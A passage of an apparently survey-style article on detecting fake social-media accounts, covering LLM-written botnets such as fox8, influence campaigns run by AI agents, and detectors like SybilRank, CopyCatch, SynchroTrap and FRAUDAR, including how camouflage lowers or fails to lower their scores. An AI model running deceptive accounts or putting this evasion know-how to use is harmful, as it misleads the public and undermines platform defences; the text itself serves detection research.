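An operator can use real accounts instead of making fake ones look real. A study by He and colleagues describes websites and chat groups whose members star each other's projects, and companies that offer gifts in return for stars. Studies of other social networks have found sellers who pay real people to like or follow, which is called crowdturfing. De Cristofaro and colleagues also mention malware and malicious browser extensions as possible sources of fake likes. These would presumably use people's accounts without their knowledge.

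Real accounts that give false stars or likes need no camouflage because their profiles, friends and past activity are genuine. In formal terms, the attack changes one edge and leaves all the attributes the same. It does not fit the usual definition of a node-classification attack very well, because the star or like is false but the account's correct label is "genuine". A detector that classifies accounts can therefore label all of them correctly and still accept every false star.

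Looking at groups helps only if the same accounts repeatedly act together. Members of an exchange who star dozens of each other's projects might produce a lockstep pattern. But someone who stars one project for a free T-shirt probably won't, and StarScout's other pattern applies only to accounts that do almost nothing else. When He and colleagues inspected some of the more realistic accounts by hand, they sometimes couldn't tell from the profile whether the account belonged to a real person.

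### What language models change

Before language models, an operator who wanted varied and relevant posts had to write or steal them, as the spambots in Rome did with quotations. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, studied an early network that seems to have used ChatGPT instead. They found it because its operator carelessly let some accounts automatically post ChatGPT's refusals, which often began with a phrase like "as an AI language model". A search of Twitter for the phrase found 9,112 accounts. In a sample of 100, about three quarters probably belonged to people sharing ChatGPT's answers. But some of the others kept linking to the same three websites, which led Yang and Menczer to 1,140 accounts that they named fox8 after one of the sites.

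All 1,140 fox8 accounts in the study were among the 9,112 accounts that had posted the phrase. The study therefore misses any fox8 account that never posted it, and any operator who filtered out refusals.

The fox8 accounts imitated ordinary users by posting selfies stolen from other sites and keeping a balanced mix of original tweets (26%), replies (36%) and retweets or quotes (38%). Most were more than seven years old. They also followed, liked and replied to accounts outside the network. On average, each followed 140 accounts, of which only about 13 belonged to fox8. If most of the others were genuine, most of the neighbors that a GCN averages over for a fox8 account would be genuine users.

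Yang and Menczer found that leading detectors of machine-written text could not reliably distinguish the fox8 accounts from humans. As a group, however, the accounts were too uniform. Nearly all of them had a similar number of followers within the network, whereas follower counts on Twitter usually vary enormously. They also had much the same mix of tweets, replies and retweets, while the human accounts used for comparison varied widely. Fox8 accounts were about 12 times as likely to reply to each other as were the other users who had posted the phrase about language models, even though those users had at least one interest in common.

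AI-generated material has since become common in influence operations. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) found some form of generative AI in every covert influence network it describes, though sometimes only a profile photo. A Russian network went further, using photos and videos of the same invented people, and biographies and research articles to support their stories. The Record (2026) reports that an Iranian network on Instagram, which Meta announced in March, used invented journalists and commentators to build relationships with Americans before introducing any politics, while a second layer of accounts amplified the posts. Operators can also generate comments in bulk. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* lists mass commenting among the activities of another Iranian operation in October 2026.

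In these cases, the public has to rely largely on the companies' own investigations to know that the accounts were fake. Meta can check login and device data that outsiders never see. It says in its chapter on scams that the most useful signals often come from behaviour rather than content, because dormant accounts post nothing for a classifier to read and engagement bait looks like any other post. This agrees with the findings on fox8. A language model can give an account a better profile and better comments, but the accounts still have to promote the same thing.

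### Accounts run by AI agents

A language model can also control what an account does. In September 2026, *The New York Times* published an investigation into fake accounts run by AI agents, programs that can operate other software and carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions. According to The Jerusalem Post's summary, *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse*, state-backed groups in China and Iran and two private Israeli firms used Chinese open-source models to run thousands of accounts. Hundreds of agents opened accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled in the profiles by themselves. US officials told the *Times* that this was one of the first times agents built on Chinese models had handled every stage of a campaign.

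Maor Sellek, co-founder of IntelEye, one of the Israeli firms, said that it had bought 10,000 accounts and handed them over to agents, but only about 1,000 of the accounts worked. The agents commented on posts to increase engagement, but the newspaper reported Sellek as saying they had little success. IntelEye says this was defensive research and denies running influence campaigns. The investigation found that IntelEye's accounts had posted both for and against Israel's prime minister before an election.

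These reports show that agents have run fake accounts on real platforms, but not how well the accounts passed as human. The claim that agents opened accounts by themselves rests largely on US officials and unnamed investigators, and IntelEye had bought its accounts ready-made. *More sophistication, less slop*, by Two Six Technologies, a contractor that tracks influence operations, suggests that account opening by agents was not yet widespread on X. The contractor estimated that China and Russia each had between 5,000 and 11,000 active fake accounts there, with no major increase over three years. Operators mostly reused old accounts for new campaigns. The contractor suggests that they may lack the skills to have agents open new ones, or that X may block such attempts well enough. Old accounts also have the advantage of a history, which new ones can't quickly acquire.

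### Simulations and forecasts

In *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams*, Grimme (2026) tested a detection method by planting campaigns of GPT-written messages in real streams of posts. A classifier judged whether each message was machine-written, and the method combined these judgements by user, time and topic. A single wrong judgement matters less this way, because a campaign shows up as many suspicious messages on one topic within a short period. The method clearly recovered the planted campaigns.

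Grimme then applied it to posts about the 2024 US presidential election and found growing amounts of machine-written text and coordinated activity. This is weaker evidence than the result for planted campaigns, because no list shows which election posts came from a language model. Combining many judgements reduces random errors, but it cannot correct a classifier that consistently mistakes one kind of human writing for a machine's. Many real people also use language models to polish their posts, and if supporters of a candidate do so after the same debate, their posts could look much like a campaign.

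In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025), published in *Science* in 2026, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn of swarms of cooperating AI agents that adapt to the people around them and mimic human social behaviour. This is a forecast based on what the technology makes possible, and they say its eventual impact is not settled.

If such swarms appear, they could lack some of the regularities that exposed earlier networks. Agents could give each account its own schedule, mix of posts and number of followers, whereas fox8 seems to have used the same pattern for all its accounts. Detection may still be possible. Cresci and colleagues argued that a large enough group of bots will leave traces, however sophisticated each one is, because its members share a goal, such as making one politician look popular. But that argument leaves open how large the group must be, and how to distinguish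 it from real people who want the same thing. An operator who needs only a few comments a day from each account leaves much less evidence than one who needs 1,000 retweets within minutes.

### What removal figures leave out

In August 2026, X announced that it had "identified a bot farm of approximately 200,000 accounts", as quoted in Fox Business' *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging*. X suspected that the accounts were Chinese. Only 200 of them (0.1%) were posting about AI data centres and energy, the subject of the headline.

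Linvill, whose team had found the 37 accounts on X, also looked for these 200. He searched an archive of suspended accounts for an obscure hashtag from X's screenshots. The search returned 90 posts, all from January, and at least 59 of the accounts had received no engagement, according to TNW's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked*. Linvill concluded that no real people had seen the posts about data centres. X did not say what the other 199,800 accounts had been doing, or who ran them.

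DiResta argues in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that evidence of effort is not evidence of impact. She worked at the Stanford Internet Observatory, which used to analyse the data that platforms released after removing a network. In 2022 Twitter gave outside researchers 705,864 tweets from six Chinese and Iranian networks that had targeted the US midterm elections. About 84% of the tweets had no likes. Outsiders could use that release to measure how little attention the networks had received, which they could not do with X's announcement.

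The number of fake accounts is also a poor guide to the size of their audience. According to Antipov (2026), in *Миллион забаненных ботов в день, а толку ноль* ("A million banned bots a day, and no use"), TikTok removed more than 86 million fake accounts in the first three months of 2026, or about 960,000 a day, but six accounts in a network from Kazakhstan had nearly 493,000 followers. Meta's August report included an Iranian network of 35 accounts posing as American students, activists and designers. Combat Antisemitism Movement's *Meta Removes Iran-Linked Network That Faked American Personas* (2026) puts its following at about 79,400. Some followers may themselves be fake, so follower counts can also mislead.

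A count of removals also leaves out the accounts that the platform missed. A platform that removes 90 fake accounts may have had 100 of them or 10,000. Removals may rise because there are more fake accounts, because the detector has improved, or because one operator keeps replacing closed accounts. In the data from Cresci and colleagues, Twitter had suspended 2,462 of the cheap followers the researchers had bought but only 180 of the nearly 5,000 suspected social spambots. Someone who saw only the suspensions would have concluded that there were many more cheap followers than social spambots.

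## Can the pattern of friendships reveal sybil accounts?

One family of detection methods looks only at who is friends with whom and ignores profiles and posts. These methods rely on genuine users deciding whose friend requests they accept.

### Many accounts, few links

Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues (2006), in *SybilGuard*, proposed using the pattern of links between users to reveal sybil accounts in peer-to-peer systems, where Douceur had described the Sybil attack. They assume a network where a link means that two people know and trust each other. An attacker can open any number of accounts and link them together, but has to deceive a genuine user to get a link to them. Yu and colleagues call a link between a sybil account and a genuine user an attack edge. Someone who has fooled five people has five attack edges, whether they run ten sybil accounts or ten thousand. With ten thousand, the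 network has an odd shape, because cutting five links would separate a huge group of accounts from everyone else.

Searching a large network for such a cut is impractical, so these methods use random walks, which move repeatedly from a user to a randomly chosen friend. A walk that starts from a genuine user can reach the sybils only across an attack edge. With $n$ genuine users and $g$ attack edges, the probability that a walk of $l$ steps from a randomly chosen genuine user crosses an attack edge is at most $gl/n$. For a million genuine users and 100 attack edges, this bound is 0.2% for 20 steps and 20% for 2,000.

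The walk must also be long enough to reach genuine users in every part of the network. A network's mixing time is the number of steps after which a walk's position hardly depends on where it began. A network of $n$ users is fast mixing if its mixing time grows only in proportion to $\log n$ ($\log_2 n$ is about 20 for a million users). In a fast-mixing network, a short walk can end up almost anywhere among the genuine users but will rarely reach the sybils.

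In a network of a million users, SybilGuard sends out a walk of about 2,000 steps for each user, and one user accepts another only if their walks meet. Each node fixes in advance which outgoing link follows each incoming one, so two walks that arrive over the same link stay together from then on. All the walks that leave the sybil accounts across one attack edge therefore merge into a single path. SybilGuard accepts at most one account for each step of that path, which limits the attacker to about 2,000 accepted sybils per attack edge. *SybilLimit* (Yu, Gibbons and colleagues, 2008) reduced this number to about 10. To outnumber a million genuine users, an attacker would need about 500 attack edges under SybilGuard and nearly 100,000 under SybilLimit.

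### SybilRank

SybilGuard and SybilLimit let each user decide whom to accept. A social media company has the whole network in its own database, so it can do the calculation centrally. Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues (2012), in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*, designed SybilRank to do this. It ranks the accounts, and the company's staff inspect those at the bottom.

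The company first picks some accounts that its staff have checked and divides a fixed amount of "trust" equally among them. In each round, every account splits its trust equally among its friends and receives a share from each of them:

$$T^{(i)}(v)=\sum_{u\,\in\,\text{friends of }v}\frac{T^{(i-1)}(u)}{\deg(u)}.$$

Here $T^{(i)}(v)$ is the trust of account $v$ after $i$ rounds, and $\deg(u)$ is the number of friends of $u$. Updating trust this way gives the same result as sending out very many random walks and counting where they land. SybilRank stops after about $\log n$ rounds, divides each account's trust by its number of friends, and ranks the accounts by the result.

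Cao and colleagues give an example in which a single attack edge connects a group of five genuine users to a group of four sybils. Two of the genuine users start with 324 units of trust each. The table shows trust divided by number of friends for four of the nine accounts, each of which has three friends.

| Account | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 4 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine user who starts with trust | 108 | 54 | 48 | 43.7 | 27 |
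| Genuine user with a sybil friend | 0 | 54 | 30 | 30 | 27 |
| Sybil with a genuine friend | 0 | 0 | 18 | 18 | 27 |
| Sybil with only sybil friends | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.3 | 27 |

After four rounds, all five genuine users score at least 30 and no sybil scores more than 18. But if the rounds continue, trust keeps spreading across the attack edge until every account has the same score. SybilRank works only because it stops early, when trust has spread fairly evenly among the genuine users but not yet among the sybils.

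Dividing by number of friends is also necessary because trust among genuine users settles in proportion to how many friends they have. Without the division, a genuine newcomer with three friends could rank below a sybil with 300.

### How many sybils get through?

Cao and colleagues proved that at most on the order of $g\log n$ sybils can rank above genuine users, where $g$ is the number of attack edges and $n$ is the number of users. The proof assumes that the genuine part of the network is fast mixing and that the attack edges lead to random genuine users. With 100 attack edges and a million users, the limit is 100 × 20 = 2,000, ignoring a constant factor. If the operator has 50,000 sybils, about 48,000 of them will rank below the genuine users, and opening another 50,000 accounts will not increase the number that rank above them.

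Gaining more attack edges raises the limit on sybils. With 50,000 attack edges, the formula gives a limit of a million sybils, which is too high to constrain this operator. The formula is useful only when the operator has fewer than one attack edge for every $\log n$ sybils, or one for every 20 in this case.

The method's accuracy falls gradually as attack edges increase. In a simulation with 10,000 Facebook users and 5,000 added sybils with 1,500 attack edges, a random genuine user still ranked above a random sybil 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. More friendships among the sybils made them easier to detect, because trust from outside was then even less likely to reach any one of them. Attack edges close to the accounts that started with trust did more harm than randomly placed ones.

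### The test at Tuenti

Cao and colleagues also ran SybilRank on the complete network of Tuenti, then Spain's largest social network, with 11 million users and 1.4 billion friendships. Trust may not reach a community that has few links to the rest of the network, so the team divided Tuenti into 595 communities, inspected four accounts in each, and gave trust to those that passed.

The 2,000 lowest-ranked accounts were all fake. About 90% of the lowest-ranked 200,000 were fake, as estimated from checks of 100 random accounts in each block of 50,000. Tuenti's staff had been inspecting accounts that users reported, of which only about 5% were fake, so the ranking made their work about 18 times as productive.

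This is impressive for a method that reads no profiles or posts. But 90% is the share of flagged accounts that were fake, not the share of Tuenti's fake accounts that SybilRank flagged. Cao and colleagues estimated the second figure too, but could not publish it because of Tuenti's confidentiality rules. They had also excluded very recent accounts, because new genuine users have few friends and would have ranked low. Above the 200,000 lowest-ranked accounts, the share of fakes fell abruptly to about 50% and then to 10%. Cao and colleagues attribute this to fake accounts that had befriended many real users and therefore ranked high.

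### Sybils with genuine friends

In *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild*, Yang, Wilson and colleagues (2011) studied how common sybil accounts were on Renren, then the largest social network in China, using data on 667,723 accounts that Renren had banned as sybils. Only 20% of them had any sybil friends (the figure is closer to 30% in the paper's introduction), and the rest had befriended only genuine users.

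Most sybils with sybil friends belonged to one connected group of 63,541 accounts. The group had 134,941 friendships among its members and 9,848,881 with genuine users, so an average member had about 4 sybil friends and 155 genuine ones. Renren had 120 million users, so SybilRank's formula would need fewer than one attack edge for every 27 sybils.

Even the links within the group seem accidental. These accounts gained their sybil friends at random points in their history, whereas an operator who wanted new accounts to look popular would have linked them to each other before approaching strangers. Yang and colleagues suggest that the operators' software looks for popular users to befriend. A successful sybil becomes popular itself, so the software sometimes sends it a request, which it will probably accept because sybils accept nearly all requests.

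Cao and colleagues replied that Tuenti was different because people could join only by invitation, which gives every fake account at least one link to its inviter. They also pointed out that SybilRank works if sybils have few genuine friends, even when they aren't friends with each other. That is correct, but it doesn't help with Renren, where the sybils in the largest group had 155 genuine friends each.

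The two studies probably also caught different kinds of account. SybilRank finds fakes with few genuine friends, and 80% of the 50,000 lowest-ranked accounts at Tuenti had no more than ten friends of any kind. Renren had found its sybils through spam filters, user complaints and a detector for accounts that send many friend requests, all of which tend to catch accounts that contact many people. Neither sample shows what a typical sybil looks like. Alvisi and colleagues cite Renren in *Communities, Random Walks, and Social Sybil Defense* as evidence of a gap between the theory's assumptions and real attacks, even though they work on such methods themselves.

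### How often do people accept strangers?

The theory assumes that attack edges are hard to get. Boshmaf, Muslukhov and colleagues (2011), in *The Socialbot Network*, tested this assumption on Facebook with 102 automated accounts, after approval from their university's ethics board. The accounts first sent friend requests to 5,053 random users, and 19.3% accepted. They then sent requests to 3,517 people who now shared friends with them, and 54.6% accepted. The acceptance rate rose with the number of mutual friends, to as much as 80%.

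The first few attack edges are the hardest to get, and each one makes the next easier. After eight weeks, the accounts averaged about 30 genuine friends each. Boshmaf and colleagues conclude that defences that assume sybils have few genuine friends won't work on a network like Facebook. People may have become more cautious since 2011, but the acceptance rate would have to fall enormously to reduce 30 attack edges per account to one for every 20 accounts.

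A company could count only close relationships, as Cao and colleagues suggest, since those are harder to fake. But networks of close relationships may not be fast mixing, in which case a short walk may miss many genuine users, who would then rank low along with the sybils. SybilLimit's designers found that walks of 10 to 20 steps were enough in three real networks, including one of computer scientists who had written papers together. However, Yang and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Mohaisen, Yun and Kim, which found that networks based on strong real-world trust, including the same co-authorship network, were not fast mixing.

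SybilRank can tolerate some slow mixing because it only needs random walks to even out faster among genuine users than across the whole network. Tuenti seems to have met this condition. Within its large communities, walks from random users mostly took fewer than 100 steps to even out, while walks from known sybils took much longer.

### Predicting who will accept

If some people accept sybils more readily than others, a detector can give less weight to their friendships. *Integro* describes a system that predicts from users' activity which genuine users are likely to be victims, meaning those who befriend a fake account. The system then gives all of their links a low weight and ranks accounts by a random walk that is more likely to follow links with higher weights.

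In the nine-account example, suppose the system correctly identifies the genuine user with a sybil friend and gives that user's three links a weight of 0.1 instead of 1. After four rounds, the four sybils together have about 20 units of trust, compared with 98 when all links count equally. The system can do this without identifying which of the three friends is the sybil.

Operators can't control how their victims behave, so the prediction is harder to manipulate than an ordinary profile check. Boshmaf (2016) reports that the system was up to ten times as precise as SybilRank at Tuenti, and that its prediction of victims only has to be better than chance. But that is only the minimum for the system to be useful at all, and the benefit presumably shrinks if operators start targeting people who don't resemble earlier victims.

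### Using refusals

A list of friendships leaves out the requests that people turned down. On Renren, genuine users had 79% of their friend requests accepted on average, and sybils only 26%. For a rough estimate, assume that every account has the average rate for its kind and that the answers are independent. Each refusal then multiplies the odds that the sender is a sybil by 0.74/0.21, or about 3.5, and each acceptance divides them by about 3. Four refusals and one acceptance would therefore raise the odds about 50-fold.

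Yang and colleagues combined this signal with how often an account sends requests and how many of its friends know each other. Of the 1,225 possible pairs among a genuine user's first 50 friends, about 47 were friends with each other, compared with less than one for a sybil. Simple thresholds on the three measures correctly identified 98.7% of sybils and 99.5% of genuine users in a sample of 1,000 each. Renren used an adaptive version of the detector to ban about 100,000 accounts in six months, and few of their owners complained. The pattern of friendships revealed these sybils because their friends had few ties to each other, not because the sybils formed a cluster.

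Cao and Yang (2013), in *SybilFence*, added users' negative feedback to a friendship-based defence, because sybils could otherwise escape detection by befriending genuine users. Facebook later tested SybilEdge, described in *Friend or Faux* (2020). It considers both whom a new account sends friend requests to and how those people respond, since fake and genuine accounts choose different people. It ranks a random fake account as more suspicious than a random genuine one over 90% of the time, even when both have sent only a few requests. It can therefore assess the kind of new accounts that SybilRank had to exclude at Tuenti.

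More recently, *More Efficient Sybil Detection Mechanisms Leveraging Resistance of Users to Attack Requests* (Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan, 2025) defined a user's resistance as the tendency to refuse requests from sybils. If a company knows that a genuine user always refuses sybils, it can infer that any account whose request that user accepted is also genuine. Measuring resistance takes effort, so the paper's algorithms choose which users to examine in order to confirm as many genuine accounts, and find as many possible attack edges, as they can. In the experiments, several other detectors did notably better when they started from this information.

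All of these signals are weaker against an operator who builds up mutual friends. The 80% acceptance rate that Boshmaf and colleagues reached on Facebook is about the same as the rate for genuine users on Renren, though the two networks may not be comparable. A person who refuses a stranger may accept the same account once they have ten friends in common, so giving each user a single measure of resistance is a simplification.

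### Where these methods stand

In their 2025 survey, Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan describe many successors to SybilRank. SybilWalk uses known sybils as well as known genuine users, which makes it less sensitive to wrong labels. Sybil_SAN adds mentions, replies and reposts to the friendship data, on the grounds that genuine users seldom interact with a fake account even after accepting its friend request. Other methods remove weak links before ranking. Most of these methods still assume homophily, and the survey lists networks that lack it as an open problem.

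Newer methods can learn from labelled accounts how sybils or bots typically connect. In *Identifying social bots via heterogeneous motifs based on Naïve Bayes model*, Ran, Xiao and Xu (2025) look at an account together with two others nearby and distinguish 114 patterns according to who follows whom and which of the other two are bots. Each pattern counts as evidence for or against the account being a bot, so a bot that follows only humans can still be detected if it follows them in an unusual pattern. The method outperformed existing ones on four public datasets. Ran and colleagues expect methods that rely on profiles and text to work less well now that language models can generate both, which would make links more important.

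Testing any of this outside a company is difficult. According to the survey, researchers often label accounts scattered across a network, so public datasets can lack many of the links between them. These datasets also rarely include refused requests, which platforms keep private. When the links are follows, only the follows an account receives from genuine users can indicate trust.

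## When does camouflage defeat the detection of abnormal likes, follows and reviews?

An account with many genuine friends can pass a test based on friendships. But if it sells likes, follows or reviews, it must also deliver them to its customers. Many accounts therefore deliver to the same customers at about the same time, as with the fake stars on GitHub. Several detectors look for this overlap. Whether camouflage hides it depends mostly on how the detector's score changes when an account adds ordinary activity.

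### Why paid activity is synchronised

Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*, give two economic reasons for this overlap. Operators pay for computers and account maintenance, so they run many accounts from a few machines within a limited time. Their customers also set deadlines, typically wanting a certain number of likes or friends within a certain number of days. In one case, 450 Facebook accounts spent a week uploading photos that promoted diet pills, switching among a small set of IP addresses. Uploads from 450 ordinary accounts were far more spread out in time and came from many more addresses.

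The resulting groups can be very large. *Inferring Strange Behavior from Connectivity Pattern in Social Networks* describes 83,208 followers on the Chinese platform Weibo who followed the same group of accounts. They made 81.3% of all the possible follows between the two groups.

### CopyCatch: the same pages at the same times

*CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) describes a program that Facebook used to find groups of accounts that liked the same pages at about the same times. A group is suspicious if at least $n$ accounts have all liked the same $m$ pages and, for each page, their likes fell within a window of length $2\Delta t$. Each page has its own window, so the accounts can't avoid detection by waiting six months between liking one customer's page and the next. The rule doesn't count an account's other likes, so camouflage doesn't change whether a group is suspicious.

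To show how much the rule restricts a seller, Beutel and colleagues consider one who has $N'$ accounts and $M'$ customers, and serves the customers in turn with as many accounts as possible. Without waiting, this seller can deliver at most

$$(m-1)N'+(n-1)M'-(n-1)(m-1)$$

likes. Facebook keeps its actual settings secret, but the paper uses $n=20$ accounts, $m=5$ pages and a window of one week as an example. With 1,000 accounts and 100 customers, the first four customers can get 1,000 likes each, and each of the other 96 can get only 19. The total is 5,824, compared with 100,000 if there were no rule. Each later customer can then receive 19 more likes per week, so an order for 1,000 would take about a year.

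This limit applies only to a seller who uses this greedy method. If 200 randomly chosen accounts liked each of the 100 pages, for a total of 20,000 likes, any five pages would share an average of $1{,}000\times0.2^5=0.32$ accounts, far below the 20 that trigger the rule. Facebook's version is harder to avoid, because an account only has to match a set share of the pages. Beutel and colleagues did not know the best strategy. Finding it extends a problem that Kazimierz Zarankiewicz posed in 1951, which was still unsolved in general when they wrote.

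Searching for every such group is impractical, so CopyCatch starts from randomly chosen likes. It finds other accounts that liked the same page at about the same time, checks which other pages they have in common, and adjusts the set of pages and the time windows over several rounds. In tests with planted attacks, a single run often missed groups that barely met the definition but found nearly all the accounts in larger groups.

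Facebook investigated 22 randomly chosen groups that CopyCatch had caught in February 2013, and all 22 had produced likes by deceit. Because the sample was small, up to about 13% of the groups caught could still have been innocent. Only five of the 22 consisted of fake accounts. Malicious browser extensions were behind 13, and the rest involved other malware, stolen passwords or tricking people into liking a page. Most of the groups therefore involved real people's accounts, but CopyCatch could still find them because it uses only the shared likes.

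### SynchroTrap: how much of two accounts' activity matches

A person can like a page only once but can log in or upload photos many times. Cao, Yang and colleagues designed SynchroTrap to cover repeated actions too. Two actions match if they involve the same object, such as an IP address or a followed account, and occur within a set time of each other, for example an hour. If $A_i$ is the set of actions by account $i$, the similarity of two accounts is

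$$\mathrm{Sim}(i,j)=\frac{|A_i\cap A_j|}{|A_i\cup A_j|},$$

the number of matching actions divided by the number of distinct actions by either account. SynchroTrap links every pair whose similarity exceeds a threshold and treats each connected group as a cluster. At Facebook it reported only clusters of more than 200 accounts, because nearly all the accounts in clusters of that size turned out to be malicious. It would therefore miss networks as small as the 37 accounts on X that Citizen Lab described.

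The table shows what SynchroTrap found on Facebook and Instagram in August 2013. Facebook's security staff checked a random sample from each row.

| Activity | Accounts caught | Not caught by other methods | Confirmed malicious in sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page likes | 730,000 | 555,000 | 99.0% |
| Instagram follows | 589,000 | 523,000 | 99.7% |
| Logins | 564,000 | 552,000 | 100% |
| App installations | 164,000 | No earlier method | 100% |
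| Photo uploads | 120,000 | No earlier method | 100% |

SynchroTrap added a great deal to Facebook's existing detectors and made few mistakes. Many of the accounts it caught would have passed a test based on friendships. When the team ranked them with SybilRank, which spreads trust along friendships, only about 40% of those caught through logins were at the bottom of the ranking, as were about 15% of those caught through each of the other Facebook activities. Some ranked near the top. The team classified a sample of the accounts caught installing apps as 42.9% malware victims, 28.6% fake accounts, 21.4% victims of social engineering, and 7.1% other. These percentages are exactly what 14 accounts would give, so the sample may have been tiny.

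Accounts can use camouflage to lower their similarity under this formula. Suppose two accounts make 10 and 8 follows in a week, and 6 of these match. Their similarity is 6/(10 + 8 − 6) = 0.5. If each account also follows 12 unrelated people, their similarity falls to 6/(22 + 20 − 6), or about 0.17, although they have made the same follows for their customers. SynchroTrap used this overall measure for page likes, app installations and Instagram follows. For repeated actions, it can instead compare only what two accounts did at one IP address, so activity at other addresses doesn't lower their similarity.

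Cao, Yang and colleagues argue that SynchroTrap limits even an operator with unlimited accounts, but their bound is too high to matter in practice. Over a period of $w$ time windows, fewer than $\binom{w}{\lfloor w/2\rfloor}$ accounts can act on one object without any two becoming too similar. In their example, a week divided into hours, $w=168$ and the bound is about $2\times10^{49}$ accounts. The true maximum is presumably much lower, but the evidence that SynchroTrap works comes from its results at Facebook rather than from this bound.

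### FRAUDAR: a score that camouflage cannot lower

Hooi, Song and colleagues (2016), in *FRAUDAR*, designed a detector specifically to resist camouflage. It ignores time and uses a graph in which every edge joins a user to an object, such as a product the user reviewed or an account the user followed. For any set $S$ of users and objects, it calculates a density

$$g(S)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(i,j)\in S}\frac{1}{\log(d_j+5)},$$

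where the sum covers the edges between users and objects in $S$, and $d_j$ is the total number of edges that object $j$ has. (The full version can also add a suspicion score for each node.) Edges to popular objects count for less because millions of people follow famous singers, and they would otherwise form the densest part of the graph. *Graph-Based Fraud Detection in the Face of Camouflage* (2017), a longer version of the paper, adds that a page with 100 likes, all from one dense group, is more suspicious than a page with 1,000 likes of which 100 come from that group.

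FRAUDAR starts with the whole graph and repeatedly removes the node whose edges contribute the least. When no nodes are left, it returns the densest set it encountered.

Suppose four fake accounts each follow the same four customers, who have no other followers. As camouflage, the fakes also follow a singer. The singer's other 9,996 followers are ordinary users who follow nobody else. Each follow of a customer has a weight of $1/\ln 9$, or 0.455, and each follow of the singer $1/\ln 10{,}005$, or 0.109.

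| Remaining accounts | Density |
|---|---|
| Everyone (10,005) | 0.109 |
| Fakes, customers and singer (9) | 0.857 |
| Fakes and customers (8) | 0.910 |
| Three fakes and the customers (7) | 0.780 |

FRAUDAR removes the ordinary users first because each contributes only 0.109. It then removes the singer, whose contribution from the four fakes is 0.43, compared with 1.82 for each customer. It returns the set of eight, made up of the four fakes and their four customers.

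Following more singers would not help the fakes, because the group's density would stay at 0.910. Camouflage adds edges between fake accounts and objects outside the group, so the group keeps the same nodes and internal edges. The weight of each internal edge depends only on how many followers the customer has, which camouflage doesn't change.

The argument depends on weighting edges by the popularity of the object. If each edge had weight $1/\log(d_i+5)$, where $d_i$ is the number of accounts that user $i$ follows, following 20 singers would raise $d_i$ from 4 to 24 and lower the group's density from 0.910 to 0.594. SynchroTrap's overall similarity has the same weakness, because it depends on how much other activity an account has.

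A seller has other ways to reduce the density, but they have bigger drawbacks. If each fake follows only two of the four customers, the density falls to 0.51, but the seller delivers only half as many follows. Genuine followers also lower the density. If each customer already had 9,996 of them, the four fakes' follows would have a density of only 0.22. A famous politician who buys a few thousand followers already has many genuine ones, but a little-known restaurant can't easily get them.

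### How much fraud can FRAUDAR miss?

Hooi and colleagues prove that FRAUDAR, which removes nodes one at a time, finds a set at least half as dense as the densest one. Each node in the densest set contributes at least that set's density, because otherwise removing it would leave a denser set. When FRAUDAR first removes a member of the densest set, every other remaining node contributes at least as much as the one removed. Adding up these contributions counts each edge twice, so the density just before that removal is at least half the maximum.

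No group of fakes and customers can therefore be more than twice as dense as the set that FRAUDAR returns. To turn this into a number of edges, Hooi and colleagues assume that at least a fraction $\lambda$ of each customer's edges are fake, since a smaller share would hardly be worth buying. A group of $m_0$ fake accounts and $n_0$ customers can then have at most

$$2(m_0+n_0)\,g(\hat S)\,\log(m_0/\lambda+5)$$

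fake edges, where $\hat S$ is the set that FRAUDAR returned. For example, if $g(\hat S)=0.2$ and half of each customer's reviews are fake, 50 accounts can give 100 customers at most about 279 fake reviews, or fewer than three each.

For TripAdvisor, Hooi and colleagues say that a group of 50 accounts and 100 to 1,000 products escapes detection only if it has under 2% of its possible edges, which is less than one fake review per product. They also say that a group with about 5% would stand out strongly, though that is still only two or three fake reviews per product. The formula fits the 5% figure better, since the site's 90,000 reviews among 84,000 users and products already make the whole graph much denser than a 2% limit would require.

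The proof limits how dense any group in the graph can be, but it does not show that the group FRAUDAR returns is the fraudulent one. That group might be a club of enthusiasts who all review the same books. The bound also becomes loose when a network contains dense groups of honest users. Hooi and colleagues acknowledge that FRAUDAR is unlikely to find a fraudulent group that is much less dense than the densest normal one.

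"FRAUDAR: Bounding Graph Fraud in the Face of Camouflage" tests its detection method, FRAUDAR, by adding 200 fake users and 200 products that receive their fake reviews to a sample of Amazon reviews. The fake users had either no camouflage, added reviews of random products, added reviews of mainly popular products, or hijacked accounts with genuine histories. When the density of fake reviews, meaning the share of possible user-product pairs that had one, was at least 4%, FRAUDAR scored over 0.95 in all four versions on a measure that combines the share of fakes found with the share of flagged accounts that are fake. SpokEn, an older method, reached 0.9 only without camouflage and at densities above 6%. The test was fairly easy, because a density of 4% gives each added product eight fake reviews, while products in the original sample had only about one review on average.

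The test on Twitter is more informative because the researchers did not plant the fraud themselves. In a 2009 graph with 41.7 million users and 1.47 billion follows, FRAUDAR found 4,031 accounts that had made 68% of the possible follows to a group of 4,313 others. The researchers then used profiles and tweets to label random samples of these accounts and of other users, without knowing which group each account came from.

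| Group | Fraudulent, deleted or suspended |
|---|---|
| Followers in the dense group | 57% |
| Accounts they followed | 40% |
| Other accounts with similar numbers of followers | 25% |
| Random other accounts | 12% |

41% of the sampled followers and 26% of the accounts they followed had advertised one of two services that sell followers, which almost nobody in the comparison groups had done. This is strong evidence that the group as a whole was buying or selling follows, but weaker evidence that any particular member was fake, since 43% of the followers showed none of the signs of fraud and a real person who wants to be popular can also advertise such a service.

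Later methods combine density with timing. *HoloScope* (2017) looks for both dense groups and sudden spikes in activity, and it outperformed competing methods on labelled data from Sina Weibo.

### OddBall: camouflage that restores the usual pattern

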